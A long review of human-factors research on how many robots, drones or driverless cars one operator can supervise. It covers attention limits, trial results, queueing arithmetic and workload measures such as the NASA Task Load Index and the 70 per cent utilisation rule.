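Wickens and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment by Moray and Rotenberg in which people monitored four simulated heating and water systems. When a second system failed 75 seconds after the first, participants took much longer to notice the second failure. Moray and Rotenberg called this cognitive lockup. In a later study by Kerstholt and others, participants could temporarily stabilise one faulty system while they dealt with another. Most never did, although it would have given better results, but some switched between faults very effectively.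 An operator's tendency to lock on to one problem may therefore affect how many robots they can watch, and an average for the whole crew would hide differences between operators.

Lockup may be partly voluntary. In an earlier experiment by Wickens and Dixon, pilots who were closely inspecting a target often failed to respond to a gauge failure even when an alarm sounded. The 2003 experiment added prizes of $10 and $5 for the two best pilots in each group of six. Pilots who heard the alarms noticed nearly all the failures, including those during inspections. Wickens and colleagues conclude that people can overcome lockup by trying harder. But they did not compare pilots with and without prizes in the same experiment, so other differences between the two studies might explain the improvement. The prizes also did not remove the delays for pilots who had to find failures by eye.

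### Predicting the cost

Wickens and colleagues used their data to test three theories of how people handle two tasks at once. In single-channel theory, a person works on only one task at a time, so two tasks take as long together as they do separately. In single-resource theory, tasks can overlap but draw on one limited supply of mental effort. In multiple-resource theory, there are separate supplies, for example for seeing and hearing, so two visual tasks interfere with each other more than a visual task and a spoken one do.

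Single-channel theory explains why pilots missed things on one screen while they looked at the other. In its strict form, it also predicts that pilots will finish one job before starting the next, so a job that arrives one second earlier during the first should be delayed one second longer. But the correlation between arrival time and response time was only 0.13, which suggests that pilots often turned to the new job straight away.

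Pilots also completed the first job faster when the second arrived soon after it (the correlation between the delay and the first job's completion time was 0.68). Wickens and colleagues take this as a sign of extra effort. However, they analysed only jobs that overlapped, so the second job could arrive after a long delay only if the first job took even longer. That selection would produce a positive correlation even if pilots never sped up.

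To test single-resource theory, the researchers gave each task a demand score and added up the scores of the tasks a pilot had to do at once. They compared these totals with average performance in the six combinations of group and number of drones. The totals correlated very closely with how often pilots asked for instructions again (0.96) and how many bunkers they found (0.93). The correlations were much weaker for the share of gauge failures noticed (0.49) and the time taken to notice them (0.18). With only six averages and two strong correlations out of four, there is not enough evidence to recommend the totals as a general forecast.

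The totals failed for the gauge task because they did not distinguish seeing from hearing. A second drone added 3.7 seconds to the time pilots took to notice a failure by eye and 0.3 seconds with an alarm. Multiple-resource theory predicts an advantage for sound, and a computer model based on it predicted less interference in all nine combinations of tasks when information was given by sound. But the model also implied that pilots with sound would find more bunkers, and they did not. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the pilots gave the freed attention to the gauges instead, a choice that a model of interference cannot predict.

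Sound does not always help. In *Investigation of Multiple Resource Theory Design Principles on Robot Teleoperation*, Han, Norton and colleagues (2021) had 11 people, most of them emergency workers, drive a single robot through a course to find four hidden threats while memorising and repeating sequences of directions. Participants received the threat locations and the directions either on screen or through headphones, in all four combinations. They took about eight minutes on average with each combination, and splitting the information between screen and headphones did not significantly improve performance or workload. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The sounds were also harder to interpret than a gauge alarm, because people had to work out a threat's position from them.

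Wickens and colleagues found that no single account explained all their results. A useful forecast of how well an operator can handle several feeds would need to include how demanding the tasks are, whether they compete for visual attention, and how the operator switches between them. Their answer to whether one pilot can control two drones was "only a very qualified 'yes'", even though their autopilot worked almost perfectly.

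### Interruptions away from the feeds

Operators also sometimes stop watching all their feeds, for example to diagnose a fault or answer a colleague. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023) studied this in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, with 39 people who had never used a robot-monitoring interface. About half watched recorded video from four wheeled robots driving around a building, and the others watched video from nine. Participants had to report any robot that stopped, circled on the spot or kept turning from side to side.

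Each person monitored the robots for two minutes under each of three conditions. In one, nothing interrupted them. In another, a notification after 15 to 40 seconds of monitoring took them to a separate screen, where they answered questions about a robot that might be faulty. In the third, the notification led to a short message that they had to retype for a colleague. They could return to the robots only when they had finished.

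Most people watching four robots reported more than 70 per cent of the faults, and the share was clearly lower with nine. Neither kind of interruption significantly changed the share of faults reported or the response time.

Interruptions may still be harmful to the robots. If a robot failed during an interruption, Dahiya and colleagues started timing the response only when the participant returned to monitoring. Their measure therefore excludes the time the robot went without help while nobody was watching, which could be the most dangerous part of the delay if the robot were crossing a road.

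The faults were also frequent and easy to recognise when participants looked back at a robot. They lasted 30 seconds on average, and each recorded robot was faulty for about 29.5 per cent of the time. Before any repairs, someone watching nine robots could expect nearly three to be faulty at any moment. Participants could identify a fault from a robot's current behaviour, without remembering what it had done earlier, and Dahiya and colleagues suggest this may explain the lack of an effect. By contrast, an operator returning to a robot that has stopped halfway across a road may need to know whether it was already waiting for a car or has just lost its route.

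Participants did find the interruptions disruptive. On a 20-point scale, they rated returning to the robots after the messaging task about 3.2 points harder than after the fault questions. They also reported a higher workload with the messages. Work that concerns the robots may therefore be easier to come back from than unrelated work. But the study did not measure how long people took to understand the scene again, so it can't be used to calculate how many seconds to add to each interaction.

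### Watching many television screens

Security staff have watched banks of closed-circuit television (CCTV) screens for decades, and studies of them are the closest long-term record of how people divide their attention between many feeds. The older results are mainly of historical interest, because the screens were analogue and the staff were looking for crimes or obstructions, not supervising machines they could redirect.

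Reported detection rates fall as the number of screens rises. The IAHSS Foundation's *Physical and Psychological Limitations*, written for security staff, cites rates of 85 per cent with one monitor, 74 with four, 58 with six and 53 with nine. Ambient AI's *The Human Ceiling* cites an older experiment in which people detected about 84 per cent of staged events on nine monitors and 64 per cent on sixteen. Both sets of figures are second-hand, and Ambient AI sells software that analyses security video, so it benefits from showing that people do this badly.

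The two sources differ by 31 percentage points for nine screens, so the number of screens cannot be the only influence, and the kind of event probably matters a great deal. Detection also falls more slowly than it would if every event lasted an instant. In that case, someone who caught 85 per cent of events on one screen would catch fewer than 10 per cent on nine, because they would be looking at the wrong screen for eight events out of nine. A rate of 53 per cent suggests that many events lasted long enough for a later look to catch them, or stood out enough to attract attention.

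The recommended maximum number of screens varies with the task for the same reason. Schreibers, Landman and Pikaar (2012), in *Human Factors of CCTV*, found that most of the literature gave a maximum of 16 pictures per operator. One set of field experiments in road and rail control rooms supported 16 pictures for general surveillance with little movement and nine with a lot of movement. For reliable detection of a particular target, the recommendation was a single active screen. In a separate trial, ten traffic operators detected objects on the hard shoulder of a road more reliably, but somewhat more slowly, when they viewed one picture at a time than when they viewed four on a split screen.

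The figure of 16 does not apply directly to a robot fleet. A delivery robot's camera moves with the robot, so the whole picture changes even when nothing is wrong. This is closer to the busy scenes for which the guidance allows nine, and a robot operator must intervene as well as watch.

Control rooms often exceed these limits, and operators adapt by dropping parts of the job. Schreibers and colleagues describe a study of a control room where three people shared 1,100 camera views. After reporting an incident to the police, they turned to other cameras without waiting for officers to arrive, because waiting would have left the other views unwatched for too long. A robot operator under the same pressure might skip the final check that a robot has recovered.

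In another experiment in the same review, operators had an extra monitor for spotting new incidents while they dealt with the current one. They found the arrangement comfortable, but their performance did not improve.

Trained operators look at some feeds more than others. Stainer, Scott-Brown and Tatler (2013), in *Looking for trouble*, recorded the eye movements of two trained operators during live surveillance. Both spent more time looking at the single monitor where they could enlarge one camera's picture than at the wall of screens. They also favoured certain scenes on the wall, and these differed between day and night, which makes sense if trouble moves around a city with the time of day. A camera on the wall may therefore get very little attention even though an operator is nominally watching it.

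### Where robot operators look, and what they can report

*Attune*, the 2026 study of where operators look while watching two robots, provides similar evidence. Zhou and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 novices as they watched eight minutes of recorded video. Each robot had three camera views, and the robots did household tasks or searched a hallway for a missing person. Participants concentrated on a few of the six views, and some spread their attention more widely than others.

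Zhou and colleagues compared how often people switched to a robot during each type of activity with how much time the robot spent on that activity. People switched to robots making precise arm and gripper movements more often than the time spent on those movements would predict, and to driving or idle robots less often. One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to find a new object. An operator whose job is to find stalled robots would need to pay more attention to robots that have stopped, not less.

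People who watched the same type of scene were drawn to similar actions. Agreement among the four people in each setting ranged from 0.54 to 0.70, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), compared with 0.24 among all twelve. Differences between individuals are harder to interpret because each person saw a different combination of clips, and everyone had to talk to the robots while watching, which may have changed where they looked. The study therefore does not show that an operator has a fixed personal pattern of attention that a company could measure once and design around.

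After watching, participants replayed some of their own gaze shifts and explained why they had made each one. They could usually give a plausible reason, but several doubted that it was a real memory, because they now knew what happened next in the clip. One could not tell whether the replay had helped them remember or made them "fake remember". Others discovered that they had habits such as looking away once a scene became predictable.

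Zhou and colleagues had no independent record of participants' reasons, so they could not measure how accurate the explanations were. They also asked for the explanations only after showing participants where they had looked, so the study did not test whether operators can recall how they divided their time. Someone setting a ratio of robots to operators should therefore not rely on an operator's assurance that they check every feed regularly. Eye tracking can show how long an operator went without looking at each feed, but not whether they understood what they saw.

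## How many robots people have managed in trials

Trials in which one person handles an increasing number of robots have found very different limits. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one operator controlled one to 12 aircraft or one to eight ground vehicles. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a study of people monitoring driverless cars, attributes the variation to experiments that mix watching robots with intervening, since some interventions take far longer than others. The results are easier to understand in order of how much work each robot required, starting with the most.

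### Setting every path and aiming every camera

In *How search and its subtasks scale in N robots* (Wang, Lewis and colleagues, 2009), people used 4, 8 or 12 robots to search a simulated disaster site for victims. In the full version of the task, participants set each robot's path and controlled its camera. They performed better with 8 robots than with 4 or 12. Workload rose with each increase in team size, and performance per robot fell. Wang and colleagues considered these results consistent with earlier studies that suggested a limit of 8 to 12 robots under direct control.

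The experiment skipped the team sizes between those it tested, so eight may not be the best number. If performance rises to a single peak and then declines, the peak could be anywhere from five to 11 robots. The pattern also has less independent support than the number of papers suggests. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues, 2008) reports the same rise and fall in almost the same words, and the two papers share several researchers, so they may describe the same data.

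The operators had to navigate the robots around the site and spot victims in the video, and the experiment also tested each task separately. In one condition, participants only had to direct the robots to explore as wide an area as possible. A follow-up paper, *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2010), concluded that navigation limited the number of robots one person could control, and recommended automating it and leaving people to identify the targets. If this is right, a limit of about eight applies to robots that cannot navigate on their own, unlike modern delivery robots, which usually can.

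Cameras alone can still overwhelm an operator when each one shows a different scene. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) tested experienced military operators in a simulated drone control room. In one trial, ten operators each had three drones and three jobs: guarding a building with several entrances, following any suspicious vehicle that left it, and scanning a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events, no two at the same time. Only three operators completed the scenarios with any success, and the other seven gave up before the end.

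The same ten operators did well with two drones when both filmed the same target. One drone positioned itself automatically relative to the other, so the operator only had one camera to control. The operators kept a moving vehicle in view and locked on 42 per cent of the time with two drones, compared with 31 per cent with one. Many set one camera to a wide view and the other to a close-up without being told to. The second drone gave them another view of a scene they already understood, whereas the three-drone trial required them to follow several scenes at once.

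Porat and colleagues later gave operators tools that made a drone's camera follow a sketched line or return to a list of points by itself. With these tools, one person using three drones to report vehicles entering and leaving a building missed 3 per cent of them. A team of three people with one drone each and no such tools missed 1 per cent. The job was also simpler than the one seven operators had failed at, so the tools alone do not explain the better result. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored the fourth feed altogether.

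### Guiding cars through road works

An operator who helps driverless cars only on request has less to do for each car, but the requests can arrive together. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested this with 23 young adults with no experience of remote operation. Each participant received one, two, three or four requests at once from simulated cars approaching road works, and had 120 seconds to get all the cars through. The cars controlled their own speed and avoided collisions, while the participant decided where they should go.

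Participants guided each car by drawing a path with the mouse, placing a series of points for the car to follow, or choosing from up to three paths that the car suggested. Unless the participant zoomed out, getting one car through took at least ten inputs by drawing, seven by placing points and three by choosing. Every participant tried all three methods with every number of requests, so the experiment shows the combined effect of the work per car and the number of cars.

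Participants missed more requests as the number of requests rose, and the gap between drawing and the other two methods grew much wider with four requests. Stopped cars also waited longer for attention as requests increased. Waits were shortest with choosing a suggested path and longest with drawing, however many requests there were. Average workload on a 20-point scale rose from 5.5 with one request to 7.8 with two, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four.

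The quality of the guidance was also worse with more than one request. Colley and colleagues measured how far each car strayed from the middle of its lane, averaged along its route. The deviation was 17 per cent greater with two requests than with one, 34 per cent greater with three and 25 per cent greater with four.

The choosing method may do less well on a real road than in the simulation, because it depends on the car having found a usable path and lacking only the permission or confidence to take it. A car that has misread the scene may suggest three bad paths. The simulation also left out transmission delays, and each participant attempted each combination only once.

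Handling four simultaneous requests is also very different from supervising a fleet of four cars. Suppose an operator is responsible for 50 cars, each of which needs help 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Four or more cars would then need help at once for only about one minute in an hour. But requests are not always independent. If new road works close a main street, every car on that route may stop within a few minutes, and an operator who normally has plenty of time could suddenly face more requests than the participants did. Pilot tests had shown that four simultaneous requests were highly demanding, so the researchers went no further, although their software could handle seven.

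### Giving each robot a goal

In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007), operators had less to do per robot. Twelve people, most of them students, used teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. The operator chose each robot's destination on a map, and the robot planned its own route. When the robot reached an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a camera picture. The operator then sent the robot to an exit. Labels next to each robot's button showed when the robot had arrived, needed help with an object or was ready to leave.

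Each session lasted eight minutes, after which the maze "blew up" and destroyed any robots still inside. Participants scored a point for each object they brought out and lost a point for each robot they left behind. The best scorer won a $100 gift certificate.

The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots and then levelled off. Teams of six or eight collected only about three more objects than teams of two. That difference understates the extra work, because larger teams had to go deeper into the maze after taking the objects near the exits. Operators lost clearly more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Considering both objects collected and robots lost, Crandall and Cummings put the best team size between four and six.

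The best number of robots depends on how serious it is to lose one. Participants lost one point per lost robot, the same as the value of one object. If a robot were worth ten objects, four robots would probably have been better than six, because the extra objects would not have made up for the extra losses. A delivery company might accept more stalled robots in exchange for more deliveries if a stall only delays it by a few minutes, but not if the robot blocks a tram line.

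Some losses came from operators misjudging the time they needed. They got the robots' speed wrong, expected to find the cities faster than they did, or sent too many robots into the maze near the end. Crandall and Cummings also used a simulation to estimate which robot was best to help next at each moment, and operators chose that robot less often as the team grew.

With only two robots, operators kept changing the robots' goals and routes whenever the robots seemed to behave oddly. With larger teams, operators left each robot alone for much longer, while the average length of an interaction hardly changed. Neglect time therefore depended heavily on how busy the operator was. As a result, the basic fan-out formula gave higher answers when the measurements came from sessions with more robots, and it matched the observed four to six only with figures from the six-robot and eight-robot sessions.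 A company that measures neglect time in a cautious trial with two robots per operator could badly underestimate how many robots one person can serve.

Military operators who redirect missiles in flight also work at the level of goals. They have to act only when a missile's target or route must change. Porat and colleagues cite *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) for the conclusion that one person can supervise up to 12 highly automated vehicles. They cite other work that puts the number at four or five when the person controls the vehicles rather than supervises them.

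### Why more robots can produce less

Total performance went down in the search experiment with 12 robots, which contradicts the queue calculation. In that calculation, adding robots to a busy operator's team never reduced the number at work and only made them wait longer. The calculation left out the time a robot takes from the operator even when it does not need help.

Suppose, for example, that each robot needs help for 10 per cent of the operator's time. If the operator did nothing else, output would rise until there were ten robots and then stay level. Now suppose the operator also spends 4 per cent of their time per robot checking its feed, remembering its job and deciding whether to help it next. With four robots, this monitoring takes 16 per cent of the operator's time and leaves more than enough to help all four. With seven, it takes 28 per cent, and the remaining 72 per cent is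 just enough to keep all seven going. With eight, the remaining 68 per cent can support only 6.8 robots. With 12, monitoring takes 48 per cent and the rest can support only 5.2 robots, so the operator would get more done by switching five of them off.

Many real operators, like the drone operators who ignored their fourth feed, stop tracking some of the robots. This protects the output of the others and keeps total output roughly flat, but nobody is watching the ignored robots. Flat output could therefore hide a serious safety problem in a fleet that crosses roads.

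Poor choices make the decline steeper. An operator who helps a robot that could have waited, while another sits idle, gets less done in the same time. The work can also run short. In the maze, larger teams had to travel farther for each object, which no operator could have prevented. A fall in output per robot is therefore weak evidence of overload unless the supply of work has kept up with the number of robots.

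### Watching for faults and leaving the repair to others

People can cover more robots if their only job is to notice trouble. Before the camera trials, Porat and colleagues asked five experienced operators to monitor the engines, communications and other systems of simulated drones without controlling them. At first, each operator had five drones and compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist. Checking one drone took five minutes, so checking all five in turn would have taken 25. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

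The researchers then showed all the drones' readings at once and marked any that were abnormal. Operators now noticed most faults within about five seconds, even when the number of drones doubled to ten. In later versions, the researchers gradually added drones, up to 20. When the screen showed four summary indicators per drone, operators reported feeling that they were losing control when the 17th was added. With one icon per drone on a map, they managed 15 to 17. Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones this way.

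The researchers then added graphs to the display showing how each reading had changed over time. With these, operators could trace the source of a fault in less than five minutes in 95 per cent of cases, but diagnosis took so much of their attention that the number of drones they could supervise fell to ten. Operators often investigate a problem when they can, so a tool that helps them understand one robot may leave them less time for the others. Whether it is better for an operator to diagnose faults in ten drones or only watch 15 depends on who is available to do the diagnosis.

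The limit was lower when people had to judge traffic scenes instead of reading marked indicators. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, 24 people watched between three and nine simulated driverless cars in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England. They had to spot cars that might need manual help and pass them to a separate remote operator. According to Coventry University, where the researchers work, the participants were experienced drivers who had done little monitoring.

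Situation awareness was best with five cars, and monitoring was best with five to seven. Participants also coped with temporary surges to nine cars without a significant drop in performance. Nine was the largest number tested, so performance might collapse only with more cars. However, with only 24 participants, a modest decline at nine could have gone undetected.

People with three cars made a different kind of mistake. They often handed over control because they wrongly judged that a situation needed manual help, much as operators with two robots in the maze had meddled with the robots' routes. Starting with very few robots per operator is sensible while the robots are unproven, but operators may then intervene when the robots don't need help. A manager who counts those interventions could conclude that the robots are less capable than they are.

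### Commanding a group

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) examines how one person used group commands to direct a swarm in field exercises for OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The exercises tested swarms of ground and air robots on missions at US Army urban training sites. In the final exercise, the team's swarm commander completed the missions with about 100 robots, often in difficult conditions.

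The commander could set many robots moving with one choice and did not steer them individually. The software worked out what each robot should do. Oregon State University, where Adams works, compares the role to that of an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload with an algorithm that combines five components into an overall figure. According to the university, commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes during the exercises, and wore body sensors in the last one. The estimate frequently crossed the threshold for overload, though Adams says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that this lasted only a few minutes at a time.

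The commander worked beyond the threshold, and the missions still succeeded. One possible explanation is that the threshold is cautious. Another is that performance suffered in ways that a completed mission does not reveal. A swarm can lose several vehicles and still reach its objective because others can take their place, but a hospital cannot treat a robot carrying a patient's medicine as expendable.

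A swarm in the field also depends on many people besides its commander. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work into five roles. The commander set objectives and revised the plan, but did not directly command the robots. The other roles were a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer in charge of safety and of launching, recovering and maintaining the robots, and field support staff who did the physical work. If Adams's team needed similar help, its ratio of one commander to 100 robots is a poor guide to the total number of staff per robot. A company copying the ratio would need to count everyone who frees stuck robots, changes batteries and answers alarms.

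It is also hard to tell how much of a group's success comes from its operator. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with 16 real search missions, about ten hours in all, run with and without a human operator. The robots looked for objects such as ropes, drills and mannequins. For about 70 per cent of the time in the missions with an operator, the robots divided the work among themselves and the operator influenced their priorities, for example by marking an area to search first.

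With an operator, the robots found more objects, covered more new ground and went longer between safety incidents. Teams with an operator also found their first object sooner, but responded more slowly to information the robots sent back. In routine conditions, however, the robots scored about as well without an operator. The operator therefore helped partly by handling unusual situations, such as getting robots through places where they tended to make errors. If nothing unusual happens in a trial, one person could appear able to supervise almost any number of robots, because the robots would have succeeded without supervision.

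### What the numbers have in common

The table lists the main trials, from the most work per robot to the least.

| Trial | Number of robots | What the operator did for each | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, simulated search | 4, 8 or 12 | Set its path and controlled its camera | Better with 8 than 4, worse with 12 |
| Porat and colleagues, drone cameras | 3 | Watched its video and directed its camera | 3 of 10 experienced operators completed the task |
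| Colley and colleagues, road works | 1 to 4 requests at once | Drew, plotted or chose a path | More missed requests and longer waits as requests increased |
| Crandall and Cummings, maze | 2, 4, 6 or 8 | Chose its goals and identified objects | Best with 4 to 6; more robots lost with 6 or 8 |
| *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, driverless cars | 3 to 9 | Watched it and handed over problems | Best with 5 to 7; needless handovers with 3 |
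| Porat and colleagues, drone condition | 5 to 20 | Checked for marked faults | Up to about 15, or 10 when also tracing faults |
| Adams and colleagues, field swarm | About 100 | Commanded it as part of a group | Missions completed, with frequent short periods of overload |

Comparisons within a row are the safest, because the same kind of operator did the same job with different numbers of robots. The two trials by Porat and colleagues can also be compared, because they took place in the same laboratory with operators of similar experience. The number of robots managed fell from about 15 to fewer than three when the job changed from checking indicators to working with video, so the type of work must account for much of the difference.

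The other rows use different standards of success. The maze result is the team size with the highest score, the swarm trial counted completed missions, and the drone trial relied partly on when operators felt they were losing control. By the swarm trial's standard, eight robots in the maze might have counted as a success, since operators with eight still collected plenty of objects. The table also doesn't show how long operators could keep going. The road-works trials lasted two minutes, the drone-camera scenarios four and the maze sessions eight minutes, all far shorter than a working shift.

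The older numbers also depend on what the robots of the time could do. The simulated robots of 2009 needed a person to set their paths, and one operator could probably supervise more than eight robots that navigate by themselves. But the maze robots of 2007 always had their exact position, which many real robots still lack. Their operators never had to notice and correct position errors, as they would with robots that sometimes lose track of where they are.

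## Measuring workload and recognising overload

A team of robots can complete its mission while its operator is close to the limit. In the OFFSET exercises, the swarm commander's estimated workload often passed the overload threshold, but the missions still succeeded. Setting a ratio of robots to operators that leaves a margin therefore requires a measure that changes before the results do. The available measures do not all capture the same thing. According to *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Academies report on air traffic control, workload has no agreed definition, although several theories treat it as the overall demand on a person's limited attention.

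### Four measures

The cheapest method is to ask the operator for a rating. A widely used questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, has six items:

- mental demand: how much thinking, searching and deciding the task took
- physical demand: how much physical activity it took
- temporal demand: how hurried the pace felt
- performance: how well the person thinks they did
- effort: how hard they had to work to do that well
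- frustration: how irritated, stressed or discouraged they felt

*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim and Choi, 2019) describes a version with 21 steps for each item. On the performance item, a person who thinks they did badly gets a higher workload score. In the weighted version, the person also compares 15 pairs of items and chooses the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose an item becomes its weight.

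Suppose an operator scores the items 14, 2, 16, 6, 12 and 10 out of 20, in the order above. The plain average is 10. If the operator chose temporal demand five times, mental demand four, effort three, performance two, frustration once and physical demand never, the weighted average is 12.9. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same version.

Ratings do not interrupt the work, but Pina, Donmez and Cummings (2008), in *Selecting Metrics to Evaluate Human Supervisory Control Applications*, list several weaknesses. People forget how a task felt, and some cannot tell effort from demand. It is also unclear whether a rating reflects the average over a session or its worst few minutes. An operator who had 50 easy minutes and 10 frantic ones could reasonably give a low score or a high one.

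Another approach is to measure spare capacity with a second task. While supervising the robots, the operator also does something simple, such as tapping a finger at a steady rate or responding to a signal, and gets worse at it as the robots demand more attention. This can reveal differences in workload that don't appear in performance on the main job. For example, an operator might rescue every robot in time with either three or five robots, but slower responses on the second task with five would show that they had less attention to spare.

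The second task takes attention away from the robots, so Pina and colleagues suggest using something that is already a low-priority part of the job, such as answering text messages. The task also has to require the same kind of attention as supervising the robots. Otherwise, an operator whose eyes are fully occupied with feeds might still answer spoken questions promptly and appear to have room for more work.

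Utilisation is the share of working time the operator spends on interventions. It is calculated from the software's log, so the operator does not have to report anything. But the log usually does not record time spent watching. Someone who watches 12 feeds for an hour and intervenes for three minutes has a utilisation of 5 per cent, however tiring the hour was. The log also counts interventions the robots did not need.

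Bodily signals can track workload continuously. As workload rises, the time between heartbeats generally varies less, blinks become rarer and shorter, and pupils widen. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up changes in brain activity second by second. But Pina and colleagues say that stress, alertness and attention affect the same signals, and that it is almost impossible to tell which of them caused a change. They also report that validation studies gave contradictory results, and recommend these signals only for laboratory use.

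Pupil measurements can be hard to interpret because pupils respond to light as well as to effort. Lim and Choi compared a new control station, which highlighted urgent drones, with an ordinary one, using 30 volunteers who each supervised six simulated drones. With the new station, changes in the volunteers' pupils and gaze suggested lower workload, and they completed 97.3 per cent of missions, compared with 95.4 per cent on the ordinary station. But the new station also turned parts of the screen red, so without the mission results, the pupil measurements would be weak evidence of lower workload.

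### The 70 per cent rule

Many researchers treat 70 per cent utilisation as the point beyond which an operator's performance falls. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, trace the figure to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who modelled air traffic control as a queue. In Schmidt's simulations, the average delay rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65 to 75 per cent.

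Delays would rise this way even if the operator never tired or lost track. Suppose requests arrive at random from a large fleet, one operator answers them in order, and the job lengths follow an exponential distribution. The average wait is then:

wait = average job length × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

With 15-second jobs, the wait is 15 seconds at 50 per cent utilisation, 35 seconds at 70 per cent, 60 seconds at 80 per cent and 135 seconds at 90 per cent. The wait rises more and more steeply as utilisation increases, with no sudden change at 70 per cent. Small teams, like those in the earlier queue example, have shorter waits at the same utilisation.

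Evidence about people came later, when Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. With 16 missiles, situation awareness fell, as did performance on three separate measures. They concluded that 70 per cent utilisation was a valid threshold for predicting a significant decline. Lee and colleagues note that the threshold appeared again in a 2010 study in which operators used planning software to control several drones.

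One reason may be that busy people are slower to notice things. In *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2010), Donmez, Nehme and Cummings used busy time, or utilisation, as a stand-in for workload in a simulation and found that vehicles waited longer because of operator inattention when utilisation was high. However, Cummings took part in all three of these later studies, so the rule has less independent support than the number of papers suggests.

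Lee and colleagues found that errors rose gradually rather than suddenly as utilisation increased. They had 28 students set the speed of simulated aircraft to prevent collisions. The students worked in stretches of 75 seconds to four minutes, separated by breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds. Utilisation, counted from the start of the latest break, began as low as 33 per cent and climbed to about 90 per cent by the end of each stretch. On the fitted line, the chance of an error rises from about 30 per cent at 50 per cent utilisation to 33 per cent at 70 and 36 per cent at 90. Errors did not build up from one stretch to the next.

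This is only a partial test of the rule. Average utilisation over a whole session was always about 90 per cent, so nobody worked at 50 per cent for long. Lee and colleagues also fitted a straight line without comparing it with a curve that bends at 70 per cent. Still, the averages should have shown some sign of any sharp drop in performance at that level.

For a fleet whose operators respond to alerts, 70 per cent utilisation is a reasonable warning level, but the limit should depend on how long a robot can wait. If requests take 15 seconds each and the average wait must not exceed 10 seconds, the formula above gives a maximum utilisation of 40 per cent. The averaging period matters too, because an operator could be busy for 95 per cent of an evening rush and still have a low figure for the shift. For a team that monitors continuously, the rule is of little use unless the log includes the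 time spent watching.

### Ratings after the number of robots changes

The number of robots an operator supervises can change during a shift, as robots break down or colleagues take breaks. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's workload ratings and accuracy depend on how many robots they had just been watching. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map in a flock. The drones came in four colours, and one drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. Participants then named its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

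Hunt and colleagues ran two online studies with adults from the UK and the US. In one, 16 people saw flocks of 4 to 20 drones, and the size stayed the same or changed by two from one flock to the next. In the other, 18 people saw flocks of 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24 drones, and the size changed by up to 16. The researchers compared each result with the result for the same flock size when the previous flock had also been that size.

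Compared with when the flock's size had not changed, people rated their workload the same or lower when the flock had just grown by two, and the same or higher when it had just shrunk by two. Accuracy showed no consistent difference. Changes of four produced a similar pattern, though the effect of shrinking was weaker.

When the size changed by eight or more, accuracy depended on the previous size, but the ratings no longer did. People were less accurate after a large increase and more accurate after a large decrease. The paper plots accuracy but gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how much this would matter in practice. Someone guessing among four equally common colours would be right a quarter of the time.

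Hunt and colleagues suggest that some of the strain of a larger flock lingers after a small decrease, that people ease into a small increase, and that a large jump shocks them into a mental reset. They had predicted that larger jumps would move the ratings further from the no-change level, but the differences shrank. They still count this as support for the prediction because they attribute it to the shock. A simpler possible explanation for the ratings after small changes is that people roughly repeat their previous rating unless the flock looks clearly different. A flock that grew from 10 to 12 would then get a rating suited to 10, even if it was as hard to watch as any other flock of 12.

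The samples were small, and the paper gives standard errors but no significance tests. Seven-second clips also cannot show strain that builds up over an hour. Even so, a manager who adds robots one at a time and asks the operator for a rating after each should be cautious, because the ratings may lag behind the actual difficulty.

### Workload and awareness of hazards

An operator can have a comfortable workload and still not know what is happening around a robot. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared workload and situational awareness for a simulated car and drone. The 18 participants, students and research staff at Cranfield University in England, monitored one vehicle at a time. After about ten seconds a sound announced danger, and up to three other vehicles closed in. These vehicles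 had eight possible starting positions around the car and 14 around the drone, at three heights.

Participants watched four camera views, wore a vest that vibrated on the side the danger came from, or had both. With the vest alone, the screens were off. Each person completed three trials with each combination of vehicle and display, and rated their workload and awareness after each trial. The awareness score adds ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts ratings of how much attention the situation demanded.

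| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

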